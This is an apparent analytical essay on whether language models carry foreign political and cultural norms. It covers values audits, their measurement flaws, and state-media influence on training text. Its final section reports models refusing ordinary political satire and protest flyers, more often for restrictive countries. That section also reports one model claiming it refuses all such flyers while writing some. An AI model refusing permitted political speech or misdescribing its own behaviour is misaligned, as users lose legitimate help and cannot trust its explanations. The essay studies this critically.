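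A bigger limit for the argument about ontology is that a model picks the wrong country mostly because it lacks information about the user. It can also pick the right country and still use the wrong concepts. One of the prompts is "Rules safeguarding judicial independence". In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's top judge, told the country's courts to resist judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. An answer that listed Chinese courts and statutes as if they existed to protect judicial independence would have the ontology wrong, but the audit would still count it as using a Chinese framework.

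Results from a wider range of languages look different at first. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country. In the languages other than English, the models gave the American answer in 50 per cent of responses on average. Only 26 per cent would match by coincidence, because some countries have the same answer as the United States, such as the same drinking age. So these models did bring up the United States in other languages, which Wang and Suresh's models hardly ever did in Chinese.

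Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The most common problem Mor-Lan and colleagues found, in 17.5 per cent of responses, was a correct local answer with an unnecessary American one added. The American answer replaced the local one in 6.5 per cent. The audit's annotator looked for the main framework of each answer, so an American aside might not have changed the label. Some countries were under-represented with English prompts too, namely New Zealand, Australia and South Africa.

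One of the 44 questions is who the first president was. For a country that has never had a president, the right answer is that there wasn't one. A model that gives a name not only answers incorrectly but also implies that the country has had a political institution it never had.

### Davidson's objection

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of people having different conceptual schemes makes sense. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he took a difference in schemes to mean that people can't translate one another's languages, and considered two cases.

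If we couldn't translate anything a group of people uttered, Davidson argued, we would have no good reason to think they were speaking a language. He also considered the case where most things translate and a few don't. To interpret strangers at all, we have to assume that most of what they believe is true and sensible by our standards. When one sentence then sounds odd, we can say that they mean something unusual by a word or that they believe something unusual, and nothing forces us to choose one explanation over the other. Davidson's example is a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Perhaps he has misjudged where the mast stands, or perhaps he uses the word differently.

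The same choice arises with the Senegalese villager. Her word *demokaraasi* may mean something other than "democracy", or it may mean the same thing and she believes, as some English speakers do, that a democracy must hand out silos fairly. If Davidson is right, there may be no fact about which description is correct.

Zaghouani's argument can withstand Davidson's objection because it doesn't depend on separate conceptual schemes. Schaffer explained demokaraasi in English, at book length, which he couldn't have done if the concept were untranslatable. The argument requires only a partial mismatch, in which the obvious one-word translation leads a reader to wrong conclusions. The villager's letter gets the wrong label whether one attributes the difference to her vocabulary or to her beliefs. A model that treats her as confused also goes against Davidson's advice to read people as mostly sensible.

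Davidson does make it harder to separate an ontology from an opinion, though. The two are easy enough to tell apart for Swiss parties, where the question is who sits in the government, but much harder for demokaraasi. Saying that a model imposes an outside "ontology" can make a difference of emphasis sound like a fundamental difference in concepts.

Developers run into this problem when they want a model to give the same answer in every language. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) discuss disagreements that come purely from differences in what words mean. A model could reasonably say in Wolof that a contented village has demokaraasi and in English that it isn't very democratic. A cross-language consistency check would flag this as an error, but correcting it would make one group of speakers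 use the other's concept.

### Disagreement inside a society

People in the same society may have different concepts of democracy, though the discussion so far has treated each society as having only one. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will always dispute the proper use of certain words, with decent arguments on every side. People use such a word as praise, and the thing they praise has several parts that they can rank differently. Democracy was one of his examples. One person cares most about removing bad rulers and another about equality, and a dictionary can't settle which matters more.

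In Schaffer's interviews, party leaders stressed consensus, but ordinary people talked more about fair shares. Muslims also disagree about shura. The Saudi king appoints a council in its name, while the Tunisian politician Rached Ghannouchi has argued that it supports elected parliaments.

The American concept of democracy has also changed. Schaffer told Garškaitė, drawing on a history by the political scientist Ido Oren, that many American scholars of the late nineteenth century thought of democracy in terms of merit. In the 1930s many of them talked about equality and fairness, and they might have found the mother of twins a good image for democracy. According to this history, definitions based on free elections became dominant during the Cold War, partly because the American government wanted one that clearly excluded the Soviet Union.

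Gallie's point makes concept collapse harder to avoid. If a developer added a note defining demokaraasi as consensus and solidarity, the model would misread a Senegalese student who used the word to demand a fair vote count, because the note would collapse the student's concept into the villager's.

### Are some concepts impossible to align?

Hsieh and Lian (2026) go beyond partial mismatch in *Language Unalignability*, arguing that some concepts have no faithful mapping between languages, however good the translator.

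Hsieh and Lian's method starts with many real sentences that contain a word. An encoder, the part of a model that turns text into numbers, gives each use of the word a position in a many-dimensional space. Uses in similar contexts end up near each other, and together they form what Hsieh and Lian call a usage cloud. Their example is the Mandarin *xīnkǔ le*, roughly "you've worked hard". A boss can say it to a subordinate, colleagues to each other, and people to someone serving them, and it can be ironic. The English "good job" has fewer of these distinctions.

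A mapping sends each point in the first cloud to a point in the second. It must place the centre of the first cloud within a distance ε of the centre of the second, and keep each point's nearest neighbours in about the same order, with an average error below δ. A mapping's score is the larger of the centre error divided by ε and the neighbour-order error divided by δ. If even the best mapping scores above 1, the pair is unalignable.

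The first condition resembles a dictionary check, while the second requires that the pattern of uses be preserved. This describes the demokaraasi problem rather well. "Democracy" may be the right translation on average, since both words centre on elections, and still lose the difference between the silo and the ballot box.

The definition needs more work. Hsieh and Lian accept that two encoders may disagree about whether a pair is alignable, and see this as an advantage because they want to diagnose particular models. The tolerances are more worrying, because if ε and δ are small enough, almost any pair will fail. A poor score for "good job" is hard to interpret without knowing how well two batches of sentences with the *same* English word align. It also matters that points land on real uses of the second word. Otherwise, one could shift the whole first cloud until the centres met, and both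 conditions would hold perfectly.

The evidence is about translation in general and doesn't test a political concept. In a single run of a Google model on ten sentences in each of 204 languages, language family and the amount of available text predicted translation quality, but the writing system didn't. In nine models, the internal activity for Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, resembled that for related languages and for others with little text. The activity also tracked the amount of text closely (a correlation of 0.88). Restricting part of the extra training to the units that seemed specific to Yami worked no better than restricting it to randomly chosen units.

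Hsieh and Lian grant that none of this rules out fixing the problem with more data. They also say they aren't claiming that translation is indeterminate everywhere, so Davidson's first case doesn't apply to their view. For politics, they offer a way to measure concept collapse that someone could now try on demokaraasi, but they haven't shown that any political concept is impossible for a good translator to explain in a paragraph.

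### Fluent Indonesian, American advice

Gareth Barkin, an American anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years, thinks models' answers reflect one worldview in every language. He argued this for a general audience in The Conversation, and newspapers ran the article, including The Jakarta Post under the title *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026).

In the version that Asia Times republished, Barkin describes a friend who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. ChatGPT replied in flawless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first and to consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both languages. Their answers about *pendidikan* (education) covered personal autonomy and the job market, but mostly left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian traditions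 emphasise.

Barkin's best evidence is about *malu*. Dictionaries translate it as "shame", but anthropologists describe something closer to a shared awareness of one's place among other people. When he asked the models to define the word, their definitions included this social side. When he put the word into a scenario without asking for a definition, all three treated *malu* as a private feeling to manage through self-reflection and more confidence.

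Suppose, in a political version of this case, a woman says she felt malu about contradicting the village head in front of her elders, and a chatbot coaches her to speak up. She may have been describing how people in her village properly disagree with a leader, perhaps through a relative and certainly not in public. She may also have wanted the coaching, since Indonesians disagree about deference just as Americans do.

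The malu result distinguishes an ontology from a missing fact unusually well, because the models could supply the fact but didn't use it. It also counts against the strongest form of Barkin's claim. The University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, describes the tools as thinking with an "American mind". But Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that models give noticeably more local answers when the prompt names the culture. This looks more like a changeable default than a fixed way of thinking. Barkin's article also doesn't report how many scenarios he tried or how much the answers varied.

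*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) offers some support for Barkin. It tested models in 14 languages on a political compass, a chart with a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. The models answered in the role of people with different ideologies. Changing the language often moved an answer by 0.5 to 0.8 points but rarely changed the order of the ideologies, which suggests one shared map rather than a new one for each language. The compass may have produced some of that result, because its two axes could not capture a model organising Indonesian politics around something else.

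Barkin's findings seem to conflict with the audit, where switching to Chinese brought in a different country's institutions, but the two results may concern different aspects of an answer. A model can replace the American tax authority with the Chinese one and still describe the taxpayer as an individual with rights to assert against an agency. Testing this would require labeling the same answers for both the country whose institutions they mention and the way they portray the citizen.

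## How norms enter a model, and which values audits find

If a chatbot coaches an Indonesian woman to contradict her village head, that advice could have come from the pretraining text, from the people who rated the model's answers, or from a rule the developer wrote. The effect of the pretraining text is the easiest to measure.

### Text, raters and rules

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents. In 900 of them, people usually take disputes to court, and in the other 100 they usually take them to elders. The model has to continue the sentence "The villagers could not agree about the well, so they went to the". The table shows how often each word comes next.

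| Next word (invented figures) | Dominant-language text, 900 documents | Local text, 100 documents | All text |
|---|---|---|---|
| court | 60% | 15% | 55.5% |
| elders | 10% | 65% | 15.5% |
| anything else | 30% | 20% | 29% |

A model that matches these frequencies gives "court" a probability of 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.555, although nobody decided that courts are better than elders. If the developer sets the model to always output the most likely word, it writes "court" every time and never mentions elders.

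The model has still learned about the elders. Suppose a question names a country that half the local documents mention but only one in a hundred of the others do. Then 50 local documents and 9 others mention it, so local text has about 85 per cent of the weight. "Elders" rises to 57 per cent and "court" falls to 22 per cent. Real models don't keep texts separate like this, and what they learn from one language carries over to others. But the arithmetic gives a rough idea of why naming a country can change an answer so much.

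Post-training then shifts the probabilities. Suppose the raters all live in cities and find the court answer more helpful because they would go to court themselves. If training on their ratings doubles the weight of "court" relative to everything else, its probability rises from 55.5 to 71 per cent, and that of "elders" falls from 15.5 to 10 per cent. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes the process in similar terms.

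Written rules can have the same effect more directly. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model revises and compares answers using a list of principles. A principle about respecting individual autonomy might lead the model to favour answers that tell each villager about their legal rights, even if its author never considered disputes like the one over the well.

Researchers mostly have to guess which source of a model's norms matters most. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggests that individualist advice comes from English self-help books and relationship forums, raters from individualist societies, and users in those societies who approve of such advice, but the study tested none of these explanations. It also suggests that Anthropic's principles help explain why its model, Claude, gave such individualist advice. But GPT-5.4,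 which another company trained under its own rules, gave advice that scored slightly higher on individualism.

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) suspect that a model's norms come from post-training, because they doubt that anyone deliberately slants text on the scale of the web. But training text can tilt a model without anyone slanting it, as in the invented example, where 900 documents outweighed 100. The literature review in *Faithful or evasive?* offers some support for their suspicion, citing a study in which Chinese and American models grouped more by their developers' alignment strategy than by nationality. A proper test would ask one model the same questions before and after post-training.

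The maker of an unadapted model has therefore shaped it before a ministry in Wellington or Dakar receives it. The ministry can't tell from this which values resulted, or how strong they are.

### From survey questions to descriptions of politicians

In the best-known audit of models' values, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues gave five of OpenAI's GPT models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as trust, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and signing petitions. They then used principal component analysis, which condenses the ten answers into two coordinates, to put the models on the same map as 107 countries, as Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) explain in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. One axis runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. The other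 runs from traditional to secular values. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Tao's team also tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes* quotes a typical prompt, which asks for the answers of "an average human being born in China and living in China". Cultural prompting could bring the models closer to the named country. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that it failed for some countries and made the match worse for others.

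Later studies mostly agree that cultural prompting has an effect. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found a consistent effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a different survey to test eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Most models' answers were closest to those of the United States when the prompt named no culture, and seven models moved closer to a culture when the prompt named it. The models had trouble matching Japan and China, although two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

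In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested models in a way that was closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each figure with causes such as human rights, nationalisation or the European Union, to average the ratings by cause.

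The prompt language and the developer's region both affected the ratings. Models prompted in English, French and Spanish gave similar ratings, with relatively high scores for figures associated with equality, minority groups and the environment. Buyl and colleagues found the widest gaps between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models mostly gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

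This is the most directly political of the audits, and it doesn't rely on asking models for their opinions. But each model rated its own text, so two models could write much the same paragraph about a dissident, rate it differently, and appear to have described the person differently. The audit also can't separate the creators' views from everything else that companies in one region share, including their laws.

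### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or publicly contradict a manager. Each dilemma had three versions for each of nine countries: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence naming the country, and in English with the same sentence. The American baseline used a single English version. The models gave 840 answers in total, including 30 for the American baseline.

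Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata subtracted each country's baseline, taken from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. On average the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the baseline. The gap was 1.85 in Nigeria and 0.82 in India, but −0.43 in Japan, the only country where the advice seemed more collectivist than the people. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models had absorbed an outdated stereotype of Japan.

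The published scores don't support that very well. Averaged over the three versions, advice to Nigerians scored about 3.9 and advice to Japanese users about 3.7, so the models treated the two countries much alike. The survey baselines were 2.1 for Nigeria and 4.1 for Japan. Roughly nine-tenths of the contrast between the countries therefore comes from the survey figures, and only a tenth from the models' advice.

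The survey figures also look wrong. Japan's baseline is exactly 5 on four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those could come out as too individualist. According to the paper, a 5 means the national average is at the very end of the question's scale. That can only happen if everyone gives the most extreme answer, and the Japanese surely don't all do that on religion. The figures were more likely rescaled to fit the range of country averages. The audit also uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce, but in the same wave of the survey divorce is question 185, and question 45 asks whether more respect for authority would be a good thing. If the audit's numbering is accurate, it compared advice about marriage with opinions about authority.

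The models' advice is informative even without the baselines. Advice for English prompts that named one of the nine other countries averaged 3.71, on the individualist side of the midpoint but below the 4.23 for the American baseline. One of the judges also rated the advice about 4.6 out of 5 for stressing personal autonomy. Both judges were given each user's country, and a judge with the same leanings as the models might fail to detect them. Human raters from these countries would make the result more convincing.

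### Debate statements and political violence

Negru and colleagues tested two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5). They selected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo that related to the six cultural dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. One dimension, power distance, is how far people accept unequal power. The American models agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", and the Chinese models disagreed, which the researchers counted as greater acceptance of unequal power.

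Negru and colleagues report that each pair of models followed the pattern of its home country on all six dimensions. But that comparison used only statements on which the two pairs gave different answers, so it exaggerates how far apart they are. Across all the relevant statements, DeepSeek answering in Chinese accepted unequal power less than GPT-4.1 did in English (−0.43 against −0.10, on a scale from −2 to 2). Qwen fitted the expected Chinese profile better. The result is hard to attribute to nationality when each country has two models and they disagree this much.

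The same four models also decided which statements were relevant and what agreeing with them meant. Four people checked a sample of 56 statements and upheld nearly 95 per cent of the relevance labels, so the labels aren't arbitrary. But one statement labelled relevant to power distance is that the Electoral College should be abolished, and a Chinese model's opinion on that doesn't obviously reveal much about hierarchy in China.

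In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable 13 actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages that survey teams had used in each country. The model was stricter than people in almost every country about cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares and claiming benefits dishonestly, and its answers on these civic norms hardly varied between countries.

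On political violence, by contrast, the model was often more permissive than people are. People in nearly every country say it is hardly ever justifiable, but the model often gave answers near the middle of the scale, and its answers varied more between countries than people's do. The result comes from one survey item and one small, older model, so it is weak evidence that chatbots treat fare-dodging as inexcusable and political violence as debatable, which would be alarming. Vicario and colleagues think the answers depend on which kind of violence the model takes the phrase to mean, which could easily change in translation.

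On abortion, divorce and similar questions, the model's answers mostly fell within the range typical of Western countries, regardless of language. The paper is inconsistent about whether these answers were stricter or more permissive than those of people elsewhere. Across all 13 items, the model's answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

### Does the language of the prompt matter?

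Buyl and colleagues found large differences between languages, as did Wang and Suresh for questions about institutions, but most of the differences Negru and colleagues found were not statistically significant. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A model's description of a politician draws on what people have written about that person in the language of the prompt, and a question about labour law brings up a particular country's statutes. Whether the model agrees that organ donation should be mandatory may depend more on post-training, which a developer can apply in much the same way in every language.

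Changing the language of a prompt can also change a model's answer without bringing it closer to what speakers of that language think. The answers from Vicario and colleagues' model varied a good deal between languages but still matched Western opinion best. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found little evidence that models express the same moral values across languages. In the ten-country audit, using the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each, so averaging the two would hide the effect of language.

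Liu and colleagues had models estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer in the World Values Survey, then compared the estimates with the actual results. Switching from English to the survey's own language improved the match in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons, though often only slightly. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837, where 1 is a perfect match. With GPT-5, asking in Chinese raised the score from 0.835 to 0.860, but telling it in English to answer as a Chinese person raised it to 0.895.

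Earlier work by Esin Durmus and colleagues found no such benefit from Russian, Chinese or Turkish. They tested a single model and inferred its opinions from the probabilities it assigned to the next word. Liu and colleagues think that method is poorly calibrated, so the findings may differ partly because of how the studies measured a model's opinions.

Whether an audit finds a difference between languages can depend on how it counts the evidence. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same scenarios in English and Russian and made 22 comparisons. When they treated every response as separate evidence, 11 differences remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. When they treated each scenario as one piece of evidence, none did. The second method is the right one for a general claim about language, because 30 responses to one scenario don't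 show how a model would respond to other scenarios. The shifts were real for the scenarios tested, but they averaged only about 3 percentage points.

### When the format matters more than the country

Khan and colleagues question three basic assumptions behind most of these audits: that a model has cultural values stable enough to measure, that its values on a few issues predict its values on others, and that prompting can make it represent a particular culture. They tested all three on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

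Researchers tested stability using 180 survey questions with answers from people in 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked the model to reply with an option's number instead of its wording, neither of which changes a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. The format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that, so reversing the options could produce a larger apparent cultural difference than switching from one country to another.

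The problem also appeared outside surveys. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, then asked the models which they preferred. Making a model give reasons before its rating changed the results sharply for some dimensions, and the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks moved by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

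They also re-examined a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they made the model choose between lives in two countries, its answers showed a ranking, as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. When they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time, which undermines the idea that the ranking reflected a stable preference. The forced answers could still matter if someone uses the model for a task with no neutral option.

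To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on one or two of Hofstede's dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those based on all six. The match was barely better than chance for both human data and models, so a model that resembles Germans on respect for authority may not resemble them on the other dimensions.

Cultural prompting, which tells a model to answer as a person from a given country, came out worst. When Khan and colleagues tried it, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. Optimising the prompts with survey answers cut the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, Germans' answers would predict Nigerian opinion better than the answers of a model told to respond as a Nigerian. The comparison is probably a little unfair, because a country's figure averages many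 people, while a model at these settings gives much the same answer each time. A single Nigerian's answers would also be some way from the Nigerian average.

Using one answer instead of an average can change an audit's conclusion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with survey respondents, using the average squared difference between their answers. Between human populations, this difference ranges from 0.009 for Americans and Britons to 0.069 for Germans and Iranians. The model Mistral, reasoning before it answered, was 0.022 from Americans when Libovický sampled many answers and 0.188 when he took only the most likely one. Depending on the method, the model was either about as close to Americans as a typical Western country is or further from them than Iranians are. Even at its closest, its answers to different questions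 didn't correlate as people's do.

Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether Tao's map survives this sort of noise. They gave the ten questions to 12 models in 30 wordings, and repeated one wording with different random seeds, which are the starting numbers that vary a model's choice of words. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio's numerator adds the spread of answers across seeds to the spread across wordings, and its denominator is the spread between different models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models. A friendlier or more combative tone in the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

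Yet all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map; two others refused too many questions to be placed. The high ratios don't contradict this. σ_culture measures how much the *models* differ, so if they all gave the same Western answer, it would be tiny and the ratio would be high. The test shows that one model's exact position and small gaps between models deserve little weight, but it provides little evidence about whether the models lean the same way. Still, half the map is a large area, and the models were so scattered within it that "Western" describes them only loosely.

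### Rankings that hold while scores move

Some researchers have replaced survey questions with scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) argues that direct questions often draw neutral or safety-minded replies that hide a model's preferences. GYROval uses 224 short scenarios, each offering two reasonable courses of action. One option is either more secular or more emancipative than the other, where emancipative roughly means favouring choice and equality over obedience. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it picks that option.

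Didenko and colleagues gave the scenarios to 20 models and tested whether the models ranked in the same order on each scale when circumstances changed. They measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings agree perfectly. The scenarios cast the model in four roles: adviser, agent, someone choosing on another person's behalf, and judge of another person's behaviour. Across these roles, W was 0.74 on the emancipative scale and 0.51 on the secular one, compared with about 0.25 for unrelated rankings. The order was even more consistent when the language or the randomness setting changed.

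Scores varied a lot with the model's role. The average share across all models and both scales was 57 per cent when the model acted as an agent and 80 per cent when it judged someone else's behaviour. Models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role. Some models in the middle moved a long way, including one that went from 19th to 4th.

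GYROval doesn't resolve the problems Khan and colleagues ran into, because it used only one prompt template and always showed the options in the same order. Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify the emancipative or secular option in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore look emancipative regardless of what the scenarios said. They found no substantial order effects in a pilot, but they no longer have the details and plan a rerun with the order reversed. No people have taken the test, so it can rank models against one another but can't show that any of them is more emancipative than Nigerians or New Zealanders.

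### What survives the criticism

The finding that models generally lean towards Western answers holds up. It appears in values surveys with different questions, in models from several countries and under many wordings. Random noise wouldn't keep pushing models in the same direction. A shared habit, such as favouring the first option, could in principle, but only if it favoured the Western answer across quite different questionnaires. The size of the lean is much less secure, as are specific results such as the +0.76 for individualist advice and the reversal in Japan.

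The differences that Buyl and colleagues found over dissidents and national leaders also look fairly robust. The models wrote thousands of descriptions of named people, and reordering a list of options couldn't have changed what they wrote. Only a weaker claim about cultural prompting holds up. Naming a country usually shifts the answers, often in the right direction, but the result is a poor substitute for asking people who live there.

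The audits give decent support to Zaghouani's first premise, that an unadapted model carries particular political norms, but most of them are about family, religion and personal morality. Only a few items concern politics, and almost none test discourse norms, such as how openly one may criticise a leader. The audited models are also older than those on sale in late 2026.

Even if an unadapted model has no stable values, as Khan and colleagues' results suggest, it can still slant results consistently when the same prompt is reused. The slant might vary if every user phrased every question differently, but a ministry that sorts 22,000 submissions writes its prompt once, with the options in one order. If that order tilts doubtful cases towards "unclear", it affects all of them, and the people who wrote in have no way of knowing.

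## Whether the norms in the default are foreign

Zaghouani's second premise is that a model's norms come from outside the country where people use it. This seems to hold for most of the world, since the audits mostly found a Western lean, but those audits mainly covered family, religion and personal morality. The premise is less likely to hold when people ask about their own government in their own language, because in some countries that government wrote or approved much of the text the model learned from.

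Most of the world's Turkmen speakers live in Turkmenistan, where the state controls the press. A model that can write about the country's president in Turkmen presumably learned to do so largely from that press.

### Text the government wrote

In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this idea with six studies, five of them about China.

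They first looked for government-written text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. They compared its pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the collection. Among pages that mentioned certain leaders or political institutions, the share reached almost 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

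Companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers looked for traces of it by giving the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models were probably trained on the original text, because they completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did with common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

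Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data. The researchers started with Llama 2 13b, a small open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and trained each version further on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news on similar topics from media the state also controls, or ordinary web pages. They gave every version the same instruction tuning in English, then asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets moved the answers in the same direction, but less.

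When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China's system as a "people's democracy". Training on the scripted articles changed how the model used the word "democracy" as well as its answer about China.

This experiment shows that scripted text can cause the shift, at least in this model. It can't show how large the shift is in a commercial model, because the scripted articles came last in training, when text probably has the most influence, and Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to offset them.

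Waight and colleagues then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, both translated into one language, without knowing the language of the original prompts. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time for other questions, which is about what guessing would produce. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure for China was 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o's answers and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus's. The pattern also held for questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

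These audits show that changing the language changes the answer, but they do not explain why. People who write in Chinese might think better of China's government than people who write in English, even without scripted news. The Llama experiment gives some evidence that scripting itself contributes, because scripted news had a stronger effect than unscripted news about similar events.

The last study covers 37 countries, including Iceland, Thailand and Turkmenistan, each home to at least 70 per cent of the people who speak its official language. For each country, the researchers put about 134 questions to four models in that language and in English, and used a model to judge which answer reflected better on the country, its leaders or its institutions. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer was the more favourable one. In the countries with the most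 press freedom, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly more so.

That result is a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways. The measure is also relative, so the Turkmen answer could be rated more favorable because English text is unusually harsh about Turkmenistan. Waight and colleagues got similar results when they used Chinese or Spanish instead of English, which makes this less likely. They also checked that the models weren't just more complimentary in those languages about every country. The case is good overall, but the step from press control to the answers of commercial models is still an inference.

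The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the work on newer ones. They report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, and say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. Their *Cross-National Audit* extends the comparison to recent models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, and again finds more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

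The original paper treated a refusal like any other answer. Because refusals usually lose to real answers, a model that refused only in English would have looked pro-government in the other language. The follow-up removes this distortion by dropping any question the model refused in either language. However, some of the results then rest on a selective set of questions, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of them and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 per cent.

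A Turkmen speaker who asks an American company's model about the president in Turkmen may therefore get something close to his own account. If she asks in English, she gets more of an outsider's view, which she may well find more accurate. The government's account certainly isn't foreign, though it may not be what most Turkmens believe.

### Thai law in Brisbane

In the earlier Thai example, a chatbot offered to help write an essay criticising the king. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) suggests that several models would have refused a similar request. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post.

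In March 2026 its researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 14 per cent of the requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. The Board gives both figures for eight of the models:

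| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, and Gemini 3 Pro refused four. All three wrote every flyer against King Charles.

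For someone organising a protest in Brisbane, the Board's own example, the refusal introduces a norm that is foreign but hardly Western. In Bangkok, the refusal would match local law. The study can't show whether a user there would get the same refusal, because the researchers sent all the requests in English from Australia.

It is also unclear how much Thai law has to do with it. Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, but the Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes answered that it couldn't make flyers against any political leader, but it made all five against Donald Trump.

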